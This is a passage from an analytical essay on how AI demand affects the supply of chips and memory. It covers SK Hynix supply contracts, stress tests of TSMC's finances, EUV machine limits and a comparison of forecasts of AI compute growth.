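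At TrendForce's range of prices, the memory for a 288-gigabyte accelerator costs about $6,900 to $12,700. When a phone maker pays more for DRAM, AI chips become more expensive too, even if the phone maker never buys any HBM. If phone demand fell further, ordinary DRAM would become less profitable and HBM buyers would have more bargaining power.

That influence is shrinking as a larger share of DRAM goes into servers. Phone production is already falling, but server demand has kept DRAM scarce. Even without phone buyers, an HBM customer would have to compete with cloud companies that want ordinary DRAM for their CPUs.

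Cloud companies are paying heavily for both kinds of memory. Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion on capex in 2026, including $25 billion due to higher prices for chips and other components, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026). In August, TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that memory would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Patel had estimated about 30% for 2026. TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts for memory revenue, so 68% may be too high.

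### Who is paying for the new memory factories?

In May 2026, The Korea Times carried a report that large technology companies had offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Six people familiar with the talks said customers had proposed investing in lines dedicated to their own orders. Three said customers had offered to finance equipment such as ASML's EUV machines. One offer concerned the first phase of a factory SK Hynix was building in Yongin, South Korea.

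SK Hynix was wary of letting customers pay for production lines. It already had plenty of cash, and a customer that paid for a line might expect lower prices and a permanent claim on the line's output. Memory makers also did not want to risk backing the wrong company in the AI race, one source said. The money could not buy memory immediately either, because SK Hynix had almost no spare capacity.

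The company has since signed long-term supply contracts instead. It had signed them with about ten customers by July (박 and 권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망*) and with 14 by late October, including large cloud companies (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). The contracts usually last five years and cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices follow the market within an agreed range, and customers provide deposits or similar guarantees that they will buy what they order.

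SK Hynix has not announced any production line or EUV machine that a customer paid for. Its own board approved about 54 trillion won in August for two new factories, one in Yongin and one in Cheongju (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). *KI-Boom wird fortgesetzt* (2026) reports that the company is also spending 11.9 trillion won on EUV machines. Its operating profit in the second quarter alone was 60.5 trillion won, enough to cover the approved spending on both factories.

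SK Hynix's longer-term plans are less certain. It intends to invest 600 trillion won in Yongin and 100 trillion won in Cheongju, together about 13 times what its board approved in August. If memory prices fell sharply, the company could no longer count on one quarter's profit to pay for two factories, and it might find customers' offers of financing more attractive.

In June, Nvidia and SK Hynix signed a multi-year deal to develop and supply memory, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*. In July, Nvidia and SK Hynix's parent group announced a partnership worth more than $500 billion, covering AI data centres as well as memory. Chen (2026) reports in *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM* that they signed letters of intent, which usually don't oblige anyone to spend the money.

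The five-year contracts are better evidence of AI companies' commitment than the customer forecasts TSMC largely relies on. SK Hynix said in July that the contracts help it decide when to build and make a surplus less likely. But it has an interest in reassuring investors, and it has not said how large the deposits are or how much of the contracted memory is for AI.

The contracts also make supply less flexible for everyone else. IDC estimates that long-term agreements and committed AI orders take about half of the world's available DRAM and NAND capacity. If total supply falls 5% short of demand and the contract customers get everything they ordered, the remaining buyers get 10% less than they want. Makers of cheap phones have usually bought memory without long-term agreements, so they are likely to be among those buyers.

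Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects more such contracts to worsen the shortage in 2027. Memory makers, including Chinese companies such as CXMT, plan to add capacity in 2028, but IDC expects AI and server customers to get most of it first. IDC does not expect relief for phone and PC makers until the second half of that year. Some industry sources told other outlets that the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030.

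## Could the most advanced factories be kept going if AI spending fell?

If AI companies cut their orders, TSMC would have to decide separately whether to keep its existing factories running and whether to keep building for the next node. It has already paid for the existing factories, so it would run them as long as customers paid more for wafers than the materials, wages and power cost. It would build a new factory only if it expected enough orders, years later, to recover the cost of building it.

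Falling prices alone would probably not close an existing factory. Depreciation was a little over two-fifths of TSMC's production costs in 2025. If that share held in the third quarter of 2026, the remaining production costs were about 19% of revenue. The price of an average wafer would have to fall by about four-fifths before TSMC would save money by turning an order away.

A shortage of orders is more likely to leave machines idle. TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors in January that designers need two or three years to make full use of an advanced process. Other customers therefore couldn't quickly take over the wafers that AI companies no longer wanted.

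### Two tests on TSMC's accounts

Two tests based on TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2026 show roughly how much revenue it could afford to lose. One halves its revenue from high-performance computing (HPC), and the other removes all its smartphone revenue. Both assume that none of its costs fall except tax.

| | Actual | HPC revenue halved | No smartphone revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $46.7 billion | $30.8 billion | $36.9 billion |
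| Operating profit | $27.4 billion | $11.5 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Gross margin | 66% | 49% | 57% |
| Cash from operations | $28.8 billion | $15.7 billion | $20.7 billion |

TSMC would make a profit if its HPC revenue halved or if it lost all its smartphone revenue. In the first case, its revenue would be about the same as in the second quarter of 2025, which was about $30 billion based on growth figures in TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). In the second, its revenue would be slightly higher than its total for the first quarter of 2026.

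Halving HPC revenue is a severe test. If AI brought in a plausible $19–22 billion in the quarter, TSMC would have to lose 70–85% of its AI revenue to halve its HPC revenue, with everything else unchanged. But a smaller AI slump could still cost TSMC more than losing all its smartphone revenue, which would equal a 31% fall in HPC revenue.

TSMC would also have enough cash to keep building. If HPC revenue halved, its operations would generate $15.7 billion in cash a quarter, more than the $13.8 billion it spent on factories and equipment in the third quarter. The dividend, about $4.9 billion a quarter, would leave it $3 billion short each quarter, but its cash and securities could cover the shortfall for years.

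An AI slump would still give TSMC a strong reason to build more slowly. The company aims for a gross margin of at least 56% "through the cycle", meaning in bad years as well as good ones. Its margin would stay just above that level without phone revenue, but would fall well below it if HPC revenue halved.

In 2025 TSMC's capex was about a third of its revenue. At that ratio, it would spend about $41 billion a year if HPC revenue halved and $49 billion if smartphone revenue disappeared. Both are below its 2026 budget of $60–64 billion, but $41 billion is also what it spent in 2025, when it brought N2 into volume production. So the next node would probably still go ahead after an AI slump, but with fewer factories. The same money would also buy less capacity, because A14 capacity costs more to build than N2 capacity.

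### What the tests leave out

TSMC's depreciation will rise as new factories open. The company expected it to grow by a high-teens percentage in 2026, and most of that year's capex is for factories that will add little output before 2028. 张 reports that analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect capex of $75 billion in 2027 on average, which would bring the total with the 2026 budget to about $137 billion. Writing that off evenly over five years would add almost $7 billion a quarter to TSMC's costs.

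If TSMC's revenue then fell to $30.8 billion a quarter in 2028, its operating profit would be $4.6 billion instead of $11.5 billion, and a 15% fall in prices would eliminate it. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because TSMC will have finished writing off some older machines by then, and buildings last longer than five years. Still, the same fall in revenue would do far more damage after two more years of building.

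The factories would also be emptier than revenue suggests. According to the newsletter The Business Engineer (2026), TSMC's wafer shipments rose by only 4% in the second quarter of 2026 while revenue rose by 12%, because customers were moving to more expensive nodes. An analyst on the January call estimated that the average price of a wafer had risen by about 20% in both 2024 and 2025. If it rose by another 20% after mid-2025, the same revenue would now come from about a sixth fewer wafers. And TSMC has more capacity to fill than it did then.

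Phone and PC makers could use some of the N7, N5 and N3 lines that AI companies left, but they have little use for CoWoS packaging, so that capacity would be harder to reuse. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and the company expected a larger share in 2026. Kundojjala and colleagues expect some future Apple chips to use packaging facilities that AI companies also need, but those chips would use only part of the packaging capacity that AI companies left.

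An AI slump could also revive consumer demand, because memory would become cheaper and phone makers could bring back some of the models they have dropped. Most of those are cheap phones, though, so they would do more to fill older factories than the most advanced ones.

But a recession or financial crisis could hit the smartphone and high-performance computing (HPC) markets at once. If revenue from both halved, TSMC's operating profit would be about $6.6 billion a quarter at current prices and costs. TSMC could keep its existing factories running, but it would have much less reason to build new ones.

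### What happened in earlier slumps?

In 2001, after internet and telecoms companies cut their spending on equipment, worldwide chip sales fell by about a third and TSMC's revenue by about a quarter. That is the closest precedent for an AI slump, because the boom before it also depended on companies building networks and data centres ahead of demand. The industry still moved on to new nodes, but many companies had leading-edge factories then, so progress did not depend on any one of them. Today a decision by TSMC alone could delay most of the world's advanced chips.

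The slump of 2022–23 began with phones and PCs. TSMC's shipments fell to 3.2 million wafers in the first quarter of 2023, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC's Heroic Assumption* (2023). That was about a quarter fewer than in the second quarter of 2026. The N7 lines were underused. Several chip designers told SemiAnalysis that TSMC did not cut its prices that year. TSMC said demand for its new N3 process exceeded supply.

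TSMC kept working on its newest nodes but stopped increasing its capital spending, which averaged about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, then fell to about $30 billion in each of 2023 and 2024. Its N2 node still entered volume production at the end of 2025.

AI demand was already growing fast when TSMC held back investment in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and cloud companies then raised their spending sharply. If TSMC had invested more in those two years, it would have produced more chips in roughly 2025 to 2027, when AI companies were short of them.

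TSMC's spending cut was small. If it had kept investing at the 2021–22 average, it would have spent only about $6 billion, or a tenth, more over the next two years. More investment was lost because spending didn't grow. It isn't clear how much of that was due to weak phone and PC sales and how much to doubts about AI, but TSMC had idle N7 lines, which gave it good reason to be careful about both.

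In 2026 TSMC did the opposite, raising its capex budget while consumer markets were weak. But its own phone business has not collapsed, so we don't know what it would do if that happened. When an analyst asked in January how expensive memory would affect demand in 2027, Wei answered, "For TSMC, no impact," because most of its customers make high-end phones and PCs. He was largely right about phones in 2026, when TSMC's smartphone revenue held up even though phone shipments fell.

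### Is TSMC too cautious?

Asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous" about it, and that investing $52–56 billion without enough care would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. They had shown him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he had checked their finances.

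By July he was confident enough to raise the budget. He expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but told investors he wasn't sure whether there would be a dip before then. A dip would matter a great deal to the company because its new factories will open in 2028 and 2029.

Technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in January, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, that this caution had caused the chip shortage, because TSMC failed to raise its capex after ChatGPT came out. He thought TSMC had behaved rationally, since a foundry that builds too little only misses some extra profit, while one that builds too much still has to bear the depreciation and may have to charge less for years because of the spare capacity.

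The cloud companies bear the risk instead. If TSMC can't make enough chips in 2028, the cloud companies lose the revenue those chips would have earned, which Thompson thinks could be hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks asking TSMC to build more won't help, because it has already declined to take that risk, and that only competition would change its mind. If TSMC feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel, it would invest more, and the rival's factories would also add to the supply.

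Thompson overstates how much of a foundry's costs are fixed. He writes that "nearly all" of them are capex, but depreciation is less than half of TSMC's production costs. TSMC is also now so profitable that it could survive a much worse slump than his argument suggests. At its late-2026 profit margins, TSMC mainly risks several years of poor returns if it builds too much.

His claim about the difference in pace is better supported. The midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget range is 52% above its 2025 spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion combined in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is roughly 80% more than the year before. Some of their spending goes on land, buildings and expensive memory, so TSMC doesn't need to match their growth exactly. But its capacity has historically grown by only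 a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year.

TSMC has become bolder since Thompson wrote, and he revised his assessment in April, according to notes on his newsletter in Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026).

Competition may have played a part. Wei said in July that TSMC always considers its competitors when it plans capacity, and in October that it did not intend to leave business to others. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won work on two Tesla AI chips, AI5 and AI6, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. These are still small steps, and Wei gives the simpler explanation that AI demand kept rising.

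More competition would also make an AI slump worse for the foundries. If two companies each built enough capacity for the whole AI market, expecting to win most of it, one could have half-empty factories even in a good year, and both would in a bad year. Cloud companies would get more chips at lower prices for a while, but the weaker foundry might then decide not to develop the next node. Thompson accepts part of this trade-off, since he says competition is also the only way to get a true AI bubble.

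Kundojjala and colleagues see a more stable arrangement, in which Apple provides the predictable orders that justify new factories and Nvidia provides most of the growth in profit. They say TSMC now has "two anchor tenants instead of one". If they are right, Apple's orders for phone chips would sustain the next node when AI orders fell, and AI companies would benefit from that node after the slump.

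Apple could probably keep one node going, but not TSMC's whole expansion. Its payments to TSMC in 2025 seem to have equalled half of TSMC's capex that year, but only a third of its 2026 capex budget. Apple's business also isn't growing nearly as fast as the cost of factories. Kundojjala and colleagues put Apple's purchase commitments to all its manufacturers at $71 billion in 2022 and $56.2 billion in 2025. If TSMC relied on Apple again, it would look more like it did in 2023, when it kept its new nodes on schedule but built too little capacity for AI.

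### How secure is the money behind AI orders?

Wei's confidence rests partly on the finances of the cloud companies, which are his customers' customers. After checking those finances in January, he said the companies were "very rich". Their finances have since tightened. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that AI spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeds the cash their operations bring in.

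The $3 trillion in the title is Bloomberg's count of future commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. These commitments show that the companies expect to keep building, but they don't guarantee orders for TSMC. A company can't easily get out of a 30-year lease, but it can order fewer chips next year. Since an empty data centre earns nothing, it would have some reason to keep ordering them.

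The largest cloud companies are also borrowing heavily and were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned in November that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. It also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

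Bond sales of $300 billion equal about two-fifths of the $740 billion that the four largest spenders planned to invest. If these companies could no longer borrow and cut their spending by that much, and TSMC's AI revenue fell in proportion, TSMC would lose about $8–9 billion a quarter. That is a little over half of what it would lose if HPC revenue halved. The estimate is crude, because some of the bonds will repay older debts and the companies have other ways to raise money. They might also cut chip orders more than their budgets, especially if they had unused chips in storage.

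Financial trouble could also spread through TSMC's customers. An analyst asked Wei in July about the growing share of revenue that comes from TSMC's five largest customers. Wei said it didn't concern him, partly because the AI industry has many new companies. But new customers reduce the risk only if they don't all depend on the same sources of money. If several chip designers sell mainly to the same few cloud companies, or help finance their own buyers, they could all lose orders at once.

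By October, investors were already nervous about higher interest rates, the return on AI investment, and calls to slow down AI development. Shares in Samsung, SK Hynix and other Asian chip companies fell sharply on the day of TSMC's results, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). TSMC replied that it had seen no sign of weaker demand. It said its forecast allowed for cloud companies' finances and power supplies, and that it expected chips to be even scarcer in 2027.

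TSMC made the same argument on 23 November, when Taiwan's premier met financial and industry representatives to support confidence in the economy. Senior vice-president 侯永清 said short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth trend, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026).

TSMC knows more about chip orders than almost anyone, but orders may be a late warning of financial trouble. A cloud company that could no longer borrow cheaply would probably cut its plans for later years first, while TSMC was still busy making the chips the company had already ordered. TSMC is now building factories for those later years, largely based on customers' forecasts.

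## What does the shift mean for forecasts of AI compute?

Forecasts of AI compute usually start from its past growth rate. Some of that growth comes from AI companies buying wafers that phone and PC makers used to buy. This shift can raise AI chip output within months, but it can't add further growth once AI companies have nearly all of those wafers.

A simple identity separates share shift from the other two sources of growth, new factories and better chips:

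AI compute made per year = total wafers × AI's share of wafers × compute per wafer

Suppose total wafer production grows by 15% in a year, AI's share of wafers rises from 20% to 30%, and better designs get 35% more compute from each wafer. AI compute production then grows by a factor of 1.15 × 1.5 × 1.35, or about 2.3. If the share stays at 30% the next year, production grows by a factor of only 1.55, even though factories are expanding and chips are improving as fast as before.

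AI's share can't exceed 100%, so growth in that share can multiply AI compute by at most one divided by the starting share. The limit is a factor of 10 if the share starts at 10%, and 1.25 if it starts at 80%.

An accelerator also needs HBM and packaging, and whichever input is scarcest limits output. AI chip designers already had most of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, so they could get more only if someone built more lines. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put that capacity at 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier.

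### How much of the wafer supply does AI use?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Chiam and colleagues of SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would take just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The two sets of figures are shares of different wafer totals, so they aren't directly comparable.

| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
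|---|---|---|
| Years | 2024–25 | 2026 and 2027 |
| Nodes | N5 and N3 together | N3 only |
| Chips counted | Accelerators from four designers | Accelerators, plus the CPUs and networking chips used with them |
| AI's share | About 11% | Just under 60%, then 86% |

The choice of node makes a large difference. An N3 share excludes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are based on N5 and were due to outsell Rubin in 2026.

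A rough calculation puts both estimates on the same scale. According to Epoch AI, the world's foundries made about 445,000 N3 wafers and 640,000 N5 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. If output stayed at that level and AI took 60% of the N3 wafers, those wafers alone would be about 25% of the two nodes' combined output. Epoch AI's figure of 12% for 2025 implies that the four designers used about 400,000 wafers for accelerators that year. If they used the same number in 2026, nearly all on N5, AI's share of the two nodes would be about a third.

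A forecaster who looks only at N3 would therefore conclude that AI could gain at most another 1.7 times from taking wafers, while one who looks at N3 and N5 would conclude three times. The estimate of 1.7 is better for the next year or two, because Nvidia can't make Rubin on N5 without redesigning it. The estimate of three may be better over a longer period, since TSMC is converting some N5 machines to make N3 wafers.

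AI's extra wafers in 2025 probably came more from growth in total output than from AI's larger share of it. Epoch AI's counts imply that total N5 and N3 output rose by about half, from 2.5 million wafers in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. AI's share rose by about a quarter, if it was 12% in 2025 and averaged 11% over the two years. These counts may exaggerate the growth in wafers, because Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by a fixed price, which makes any price rise look like extra output.

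Some of the increase also came from using existing factories more fully, a gain TSMC can't repeat. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, cited reports that N5 and N3 lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100% of its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other factories.

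### How much further can AI's share rise?

If N3 capacity stayed constant, a rise in AI's share from 60% to 86% would give AI companies 43% more N3 wafers, and everyone else would lose about two-thirds of theirs. If AI companies then took every remaining wafer, their supply would grow by only another 16%.

TSMC is adding N3 capacity, which helps both AI customers and everyone else. If capacity grew by 20% while AI's share rose to 86%, AI customers would get 1.72 times as many wafers as before, and the other customers would lose 58% of theirs, instead of the 65% they would lose without the added capacity.

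But many of the phone makers losing these wafers are moving to N2, so AI companies are taking over old capacity while phone makers take up new capacity. The sum therefore has to cover both nodes. In the hypothetical example below, N3 output stays at 100 units and N2 output rises from 20 to 40. AI's share grows from 60 to 86 units of N3 and from 2 to 8 units of N2.

| N3 and N2 together | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
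|---|---|---|---|
| All wafers | 120 | 140 | 1.17 times |
| AI's share | 52% | 67% | 1.30 times |
| AI's wafers | 62 | 94 | 1.52 times |
| Other customers' wafers | 58 | 46 | 0.79 times |

In this example, other customers lose about a fifth of their wafers rather than two-thirds. AI could still multiply its wafer supply by 1.5 by taking the rest, compared with 1.16 on N3 alone. Some of the apparent shift in N3 share results from TSMC building N2 factories.

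N2 will also become a larger part of the total. In May 2026 TSMC projected that capacity for N2 and A16 would grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*. This rate is far higher than other estimates of wafer growth, but it applies to two nodes that start from a small base. In the example, 70% annual growth would raise N2 and A16 from 20 units in 2026 to 58 in 2028. If N3 stayed at 100, the total would grow by only about 15% a year.

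TSMC may not let AI chips take all of its capacity. Patel said in March that TSMC was keener to give Amazon wafers for its Graviton CPUs than for its Trainium accelerators, because it saw CPU demand as more stable. He also said that when Google asked for more accelerators, TSMC said it might supply 5–10% more in 2026, but that Google would have to wait until 2027 for the rest.

Patel exaggerated when he said in the same interview that there was no more phone and PC capacity to move to AI. His colleagues' forecast for 2027, published the same month, has AI taking most of the N3 wafers that other customers were still using.

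### How many AI chips could phone wafers make?

Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Patel estimates that equipping a gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. If AI companies took every N3 wafer meant for phones, they could equip about 8 gigawatts, or about 40% of the roughly 20 gigawatts that Patel expected companies to add in the United States in 2026.

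In a similar calculation, Chiam and colleagues estimated that a quarter of the phone wafers would make about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s. At that rate, all of the phone wafers would make about 2.8 million Rubins. Dividing 8 gigawatts among them gives 2.8 kilowatts for each GPU, including cooling and the rest of the server. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, written in 2024, uses 1.7 kilowatts for Nvidia's older H100, which has less than half as much silicon. The two SemiAnalysis estimates are therefore reasonably consistent.

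The estimates also imply only six or seven Rubins per wafer. A wafer has room for about 65 of the largest dies, and each Rubin uses two, so a good wafer should yield many more. They probably also count the N3 wafers needed for CPUs and networking chips. If the estimates count only the GPUs, they are too low.

Memory would be harder to find. Eight gigawatts of Rubin chips would need about 1.35 million DRAM wafers. Some of that memory could come from phones that would no longer be made. If each N3 wafer yields about 540 phone processors, 437,000 wafers are enough for about 236 million phones, which would use 2.8 billion gigabytes of DRAM at 12 gigabytes each.

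The 2.8 million Rubins would need about 0.8 billion gigabytes of HBM, which takes as much wafer area as 3.2 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. They would also need 1.4 million of Nvidia's Vera CPUs, one for every two GPUs, and those CPUs would need another 2.2 billion gigabytes of memory. The phones would therefore free only about half of the memory required, and AI companies would have to find the rest during a memory shortage.

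The realistic gain is much smaller than 8 gigawatts, because most of the phones that makers have stopped selling were cheap ones that don't use N3. A 5% cut in phone makers' N3 wafers would provide enough logic for about 0.4 gigawatts, and a 25% cut enough for 2 gigawatts. These would also be one-off increases in annual output. If AI companies are to add several times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026, most of that growth can't come from phones.

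### How many AI chips can ASML's machines make?

Factory space is the main limit on logic wafers for now. Chiam and colleagues said in March that TSMC would not have enough to meet demand for the next two years. Patel expects ASML's output of EUV machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, because that output takes even longer to expand.

He estimates how many machines a gigawatt of Rubin chips requires as follows.

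| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 55,000 |
| EUV exposures per N3 wafer | 20 |
| Exposures for all the N3 wafers | 1.1 million |
| Exposures including N5 and DRAM | About 2 million |
| Wafers exposed per machine per hour | 75 |
| Share of the time a machine is running | 90% |

At that speed, one machine makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so making 2 million in a year takes about 3.4 machines. Patel rounds this to 3.5. He estimates that 250–300 machines are already installed and expects ASML to make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else.

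The calculation gives a plausible result for the present. About 275 machines could make nearly 80 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The energy research firm Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of the world's EUV exposures in 2025. At that share, the same machines would make 16–20 gigawatts a year, close to the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected American data centres to add in 2026.

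Buyers of phones, PCs and other products will still want some of the exposures in 2030. With 700 machines, the ceiling for AI would be:

| Share of EUV exposures left for everything else | AI chips per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 gigawatts |
| 20% | 160 gigawatts |
| 45% | 110 gigawatts |
| 70% | 60 gigawatts |
| 75% | 50 gigawatts |

TSMC's forecast for the 2030 chip market gives some idea of which row is most likely. TSMC expects AI and HPC to account for 55% of a $1.5 trillion market and smartphones for 20%, according to Capacity's *TSMC’s $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026). If EUV use were proportional to revenue, AI and HPC would get 110 gigawatts' worth of exposures. AI alone would probably get less, because HPC includes ordinary computers and AI chips bring in more revenue per wafer than most others.

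OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, according to Patel. That would take about 26% of the exposures, so one company's plan would still leave room for a large consumer market. Several plans of that size would leave much less for phones.

If these machines became the limit, AI companies could easily afford to outbid phone makers for a larger share of the time on them. Patel puts the price of 3.5 EUV machines at about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion.

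Enverus expects much lower AI output. It forecasts that AI's share of exposures will reach only about 30% by 2030, mainly because ASML delivers more machines, not because AI takes capacity from other products. Its central forecast is 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18–35. Patel's method gives 60 gigawatts at the same 30% share, so most of the difference between the two forecasts must come from other assumptions. If American data centres add 20 gigawatts in 2026, the Enverus forecast implies very little growth over the following four years.

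### ASML's new plans

Patel said in March that ASML would make only slightly more than 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. Each machine needs mirrors from Carl Zeiss, which relies on a small number of highly specialised workers, and ASML's supply chain includes thousands of other companies.

In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to raise that by 30% in 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, two years earlier than Patel expected.

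By October, ASML was saying that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase planned for 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

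Faster production raises the 2030 ceiling only modestly, because most of the machines that will be running then are already installed or due by 2028.

| ASML's output after 2028 | Machines by the end of 2030 | Ceiling if AI uses them all |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | About 700 | 200 gigawatts a year |
| Stays at 110 a year | About 755 | 215 gigawatts a year |
| Keeps growing by 30% a year | About 865 | 245 gigawatts a year |

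These ceilings apply once every machine is running. Chipmakers need many months to assemble and test a new machine, so machines delivered in 2030 would add little to that year's output. Without them, the ceilings for 2030 would be about 170, 185 and 195 gigawatts.

Making the machines faster could matter more than making more of them. Patel ignored improvements in speed to keep his estimate simple. He used 75 wafers an hour, less than half of ASML's rating for its recent models, though real layers often need more light, and so more time, than the rating assumes. If the average machine exposed 100 wafers an hour, the ceiling with 700 machines would rise from 200 to about 267 gigawatts.

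Chipmakers are already paying to speed up their existing machines. ASML's service and upgrade sales rose from €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third, more than it had expected, because demand for productivity upgrades remained strong.

### What do published forecasts assume?

Forecasters have made very different assumptions about AI's share, and few of them use the same definition.

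| Forecast | What the share covers | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to 2030 | Leading-edge wafers used for data-centre GPUs | About 20% of the total made by 2030 |
| Dean | N5 and N3 wafers used for accelerators | At most 3% in 2023 and about 40% in 2027 |
| Chiam and colleagues | N3 wafers, including CPUs and networking chips | Just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027 |
| Enverus | EUV exposures | 20–25% in 2025 and about 30% in 2030 |

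In its 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI expected GPU production to grow by 30–100% a year and leading-edge wafer production by only 5–20%. Its central estimate was that by 2030 the industry could make enough chips to provide the equivalent of 100 million H100s for AI training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Epoch AI thought packaging and HBM would limit production more than wafers would.

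The 20% share in that study is less conservative than it looks, because it covers all wafers made over several years. Suppose AI used 5% of leading-edge wafers in 2024, its use then grew by 60% a year, and total output grew by 12% a year. By 2030, AI would have used about 21% of all leading-edge wafers made since the start of 2024, but its share in 2030 alone would be 43%.

At the top of Epoch AI's range for GPU growth, production doubles every year, and AI's wafer use could exceed the limit on its share by 2030. If AI used 5% of wafers in 2024 and its use doubled every year, it would need 64 times as many in 2030. Even if total wafer output grew by 20% a year, that would be 107% of the 2030 total. Production could keep doubling until then only if AI started from a smaller share, wafer output grew faster, or designers got more chips from each wafer.

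Epoch AI considered the possibility that AI would dominate the newest nodes. It noted that Apple had taken about 90% of TSMC's N3 output in 2023 and that Nvidia might be able to outbid phone companies. It called this plausible but left it out of its main forecast. If Chiam and colleagues are right about 2027, AI's share of N3 that year will be almost as large as Apple's was in 2023.

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 addresses the limit on wafers more directly. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25 times a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He attributed a factor of 1.65 a year to growth in chip production and 1.35 to better chips. He expected packaging and HBM to limit production until the end of 2027.

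Dean reasoned that AI had used at most 3% of N5 and N3 wafer capacity in 2023, so even if AI chip production doubled every year, AI should not use more than about 40% by 2027. Four doublings would raise a 3% share to 48% if total capacity stayed constant, but only to 27% if new factories increased capacity by 15% a year, as he expected.

Dean therefore thought wafer supply was very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. Within a year, Chiam and colleagues were calling N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest. Dean had mistakenly counted N5 and N3 as one pool, when most new accelerators needed N3. He also left out the CPUs and networking chips that compete with accelerators for the same wafers.

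The industry may have run short of N3 wafers early partly because AI demand grew faster than Dean expected, so the shortage doesn't necessarily mean his forecast for total compute was too high. Dean expected the power needs of the world's AI data centres to rise by 14 gigawatts in 2026, from 15 to 29, while Patel expected companies to add about 20 gigawatts in the United States alone.

### What happens when the share stops rising?

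Dean expected growth in AI chip production to slow from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year after 2027, as wafer supply became the limit. If factories add 15% more capacity a year, AI's rising share of that capacity accounts for most of the earlier growth (1.65 ÷ 1.15 = 1.43) but less than half of the later growth (1.25 ÷ 1.15 = 1.09).

New factories could make up some of the difference. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, projects 14% annual growth in capacity at 7nm and below, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. Epoch AI's scaling study found that TSMC's capital spending grew by 15% a year from 2014 to 2023 and its wafer capacity by 8% a year. It estimated that if capital spending grew by 50% a year instead, capacity could grow by 27% a year.

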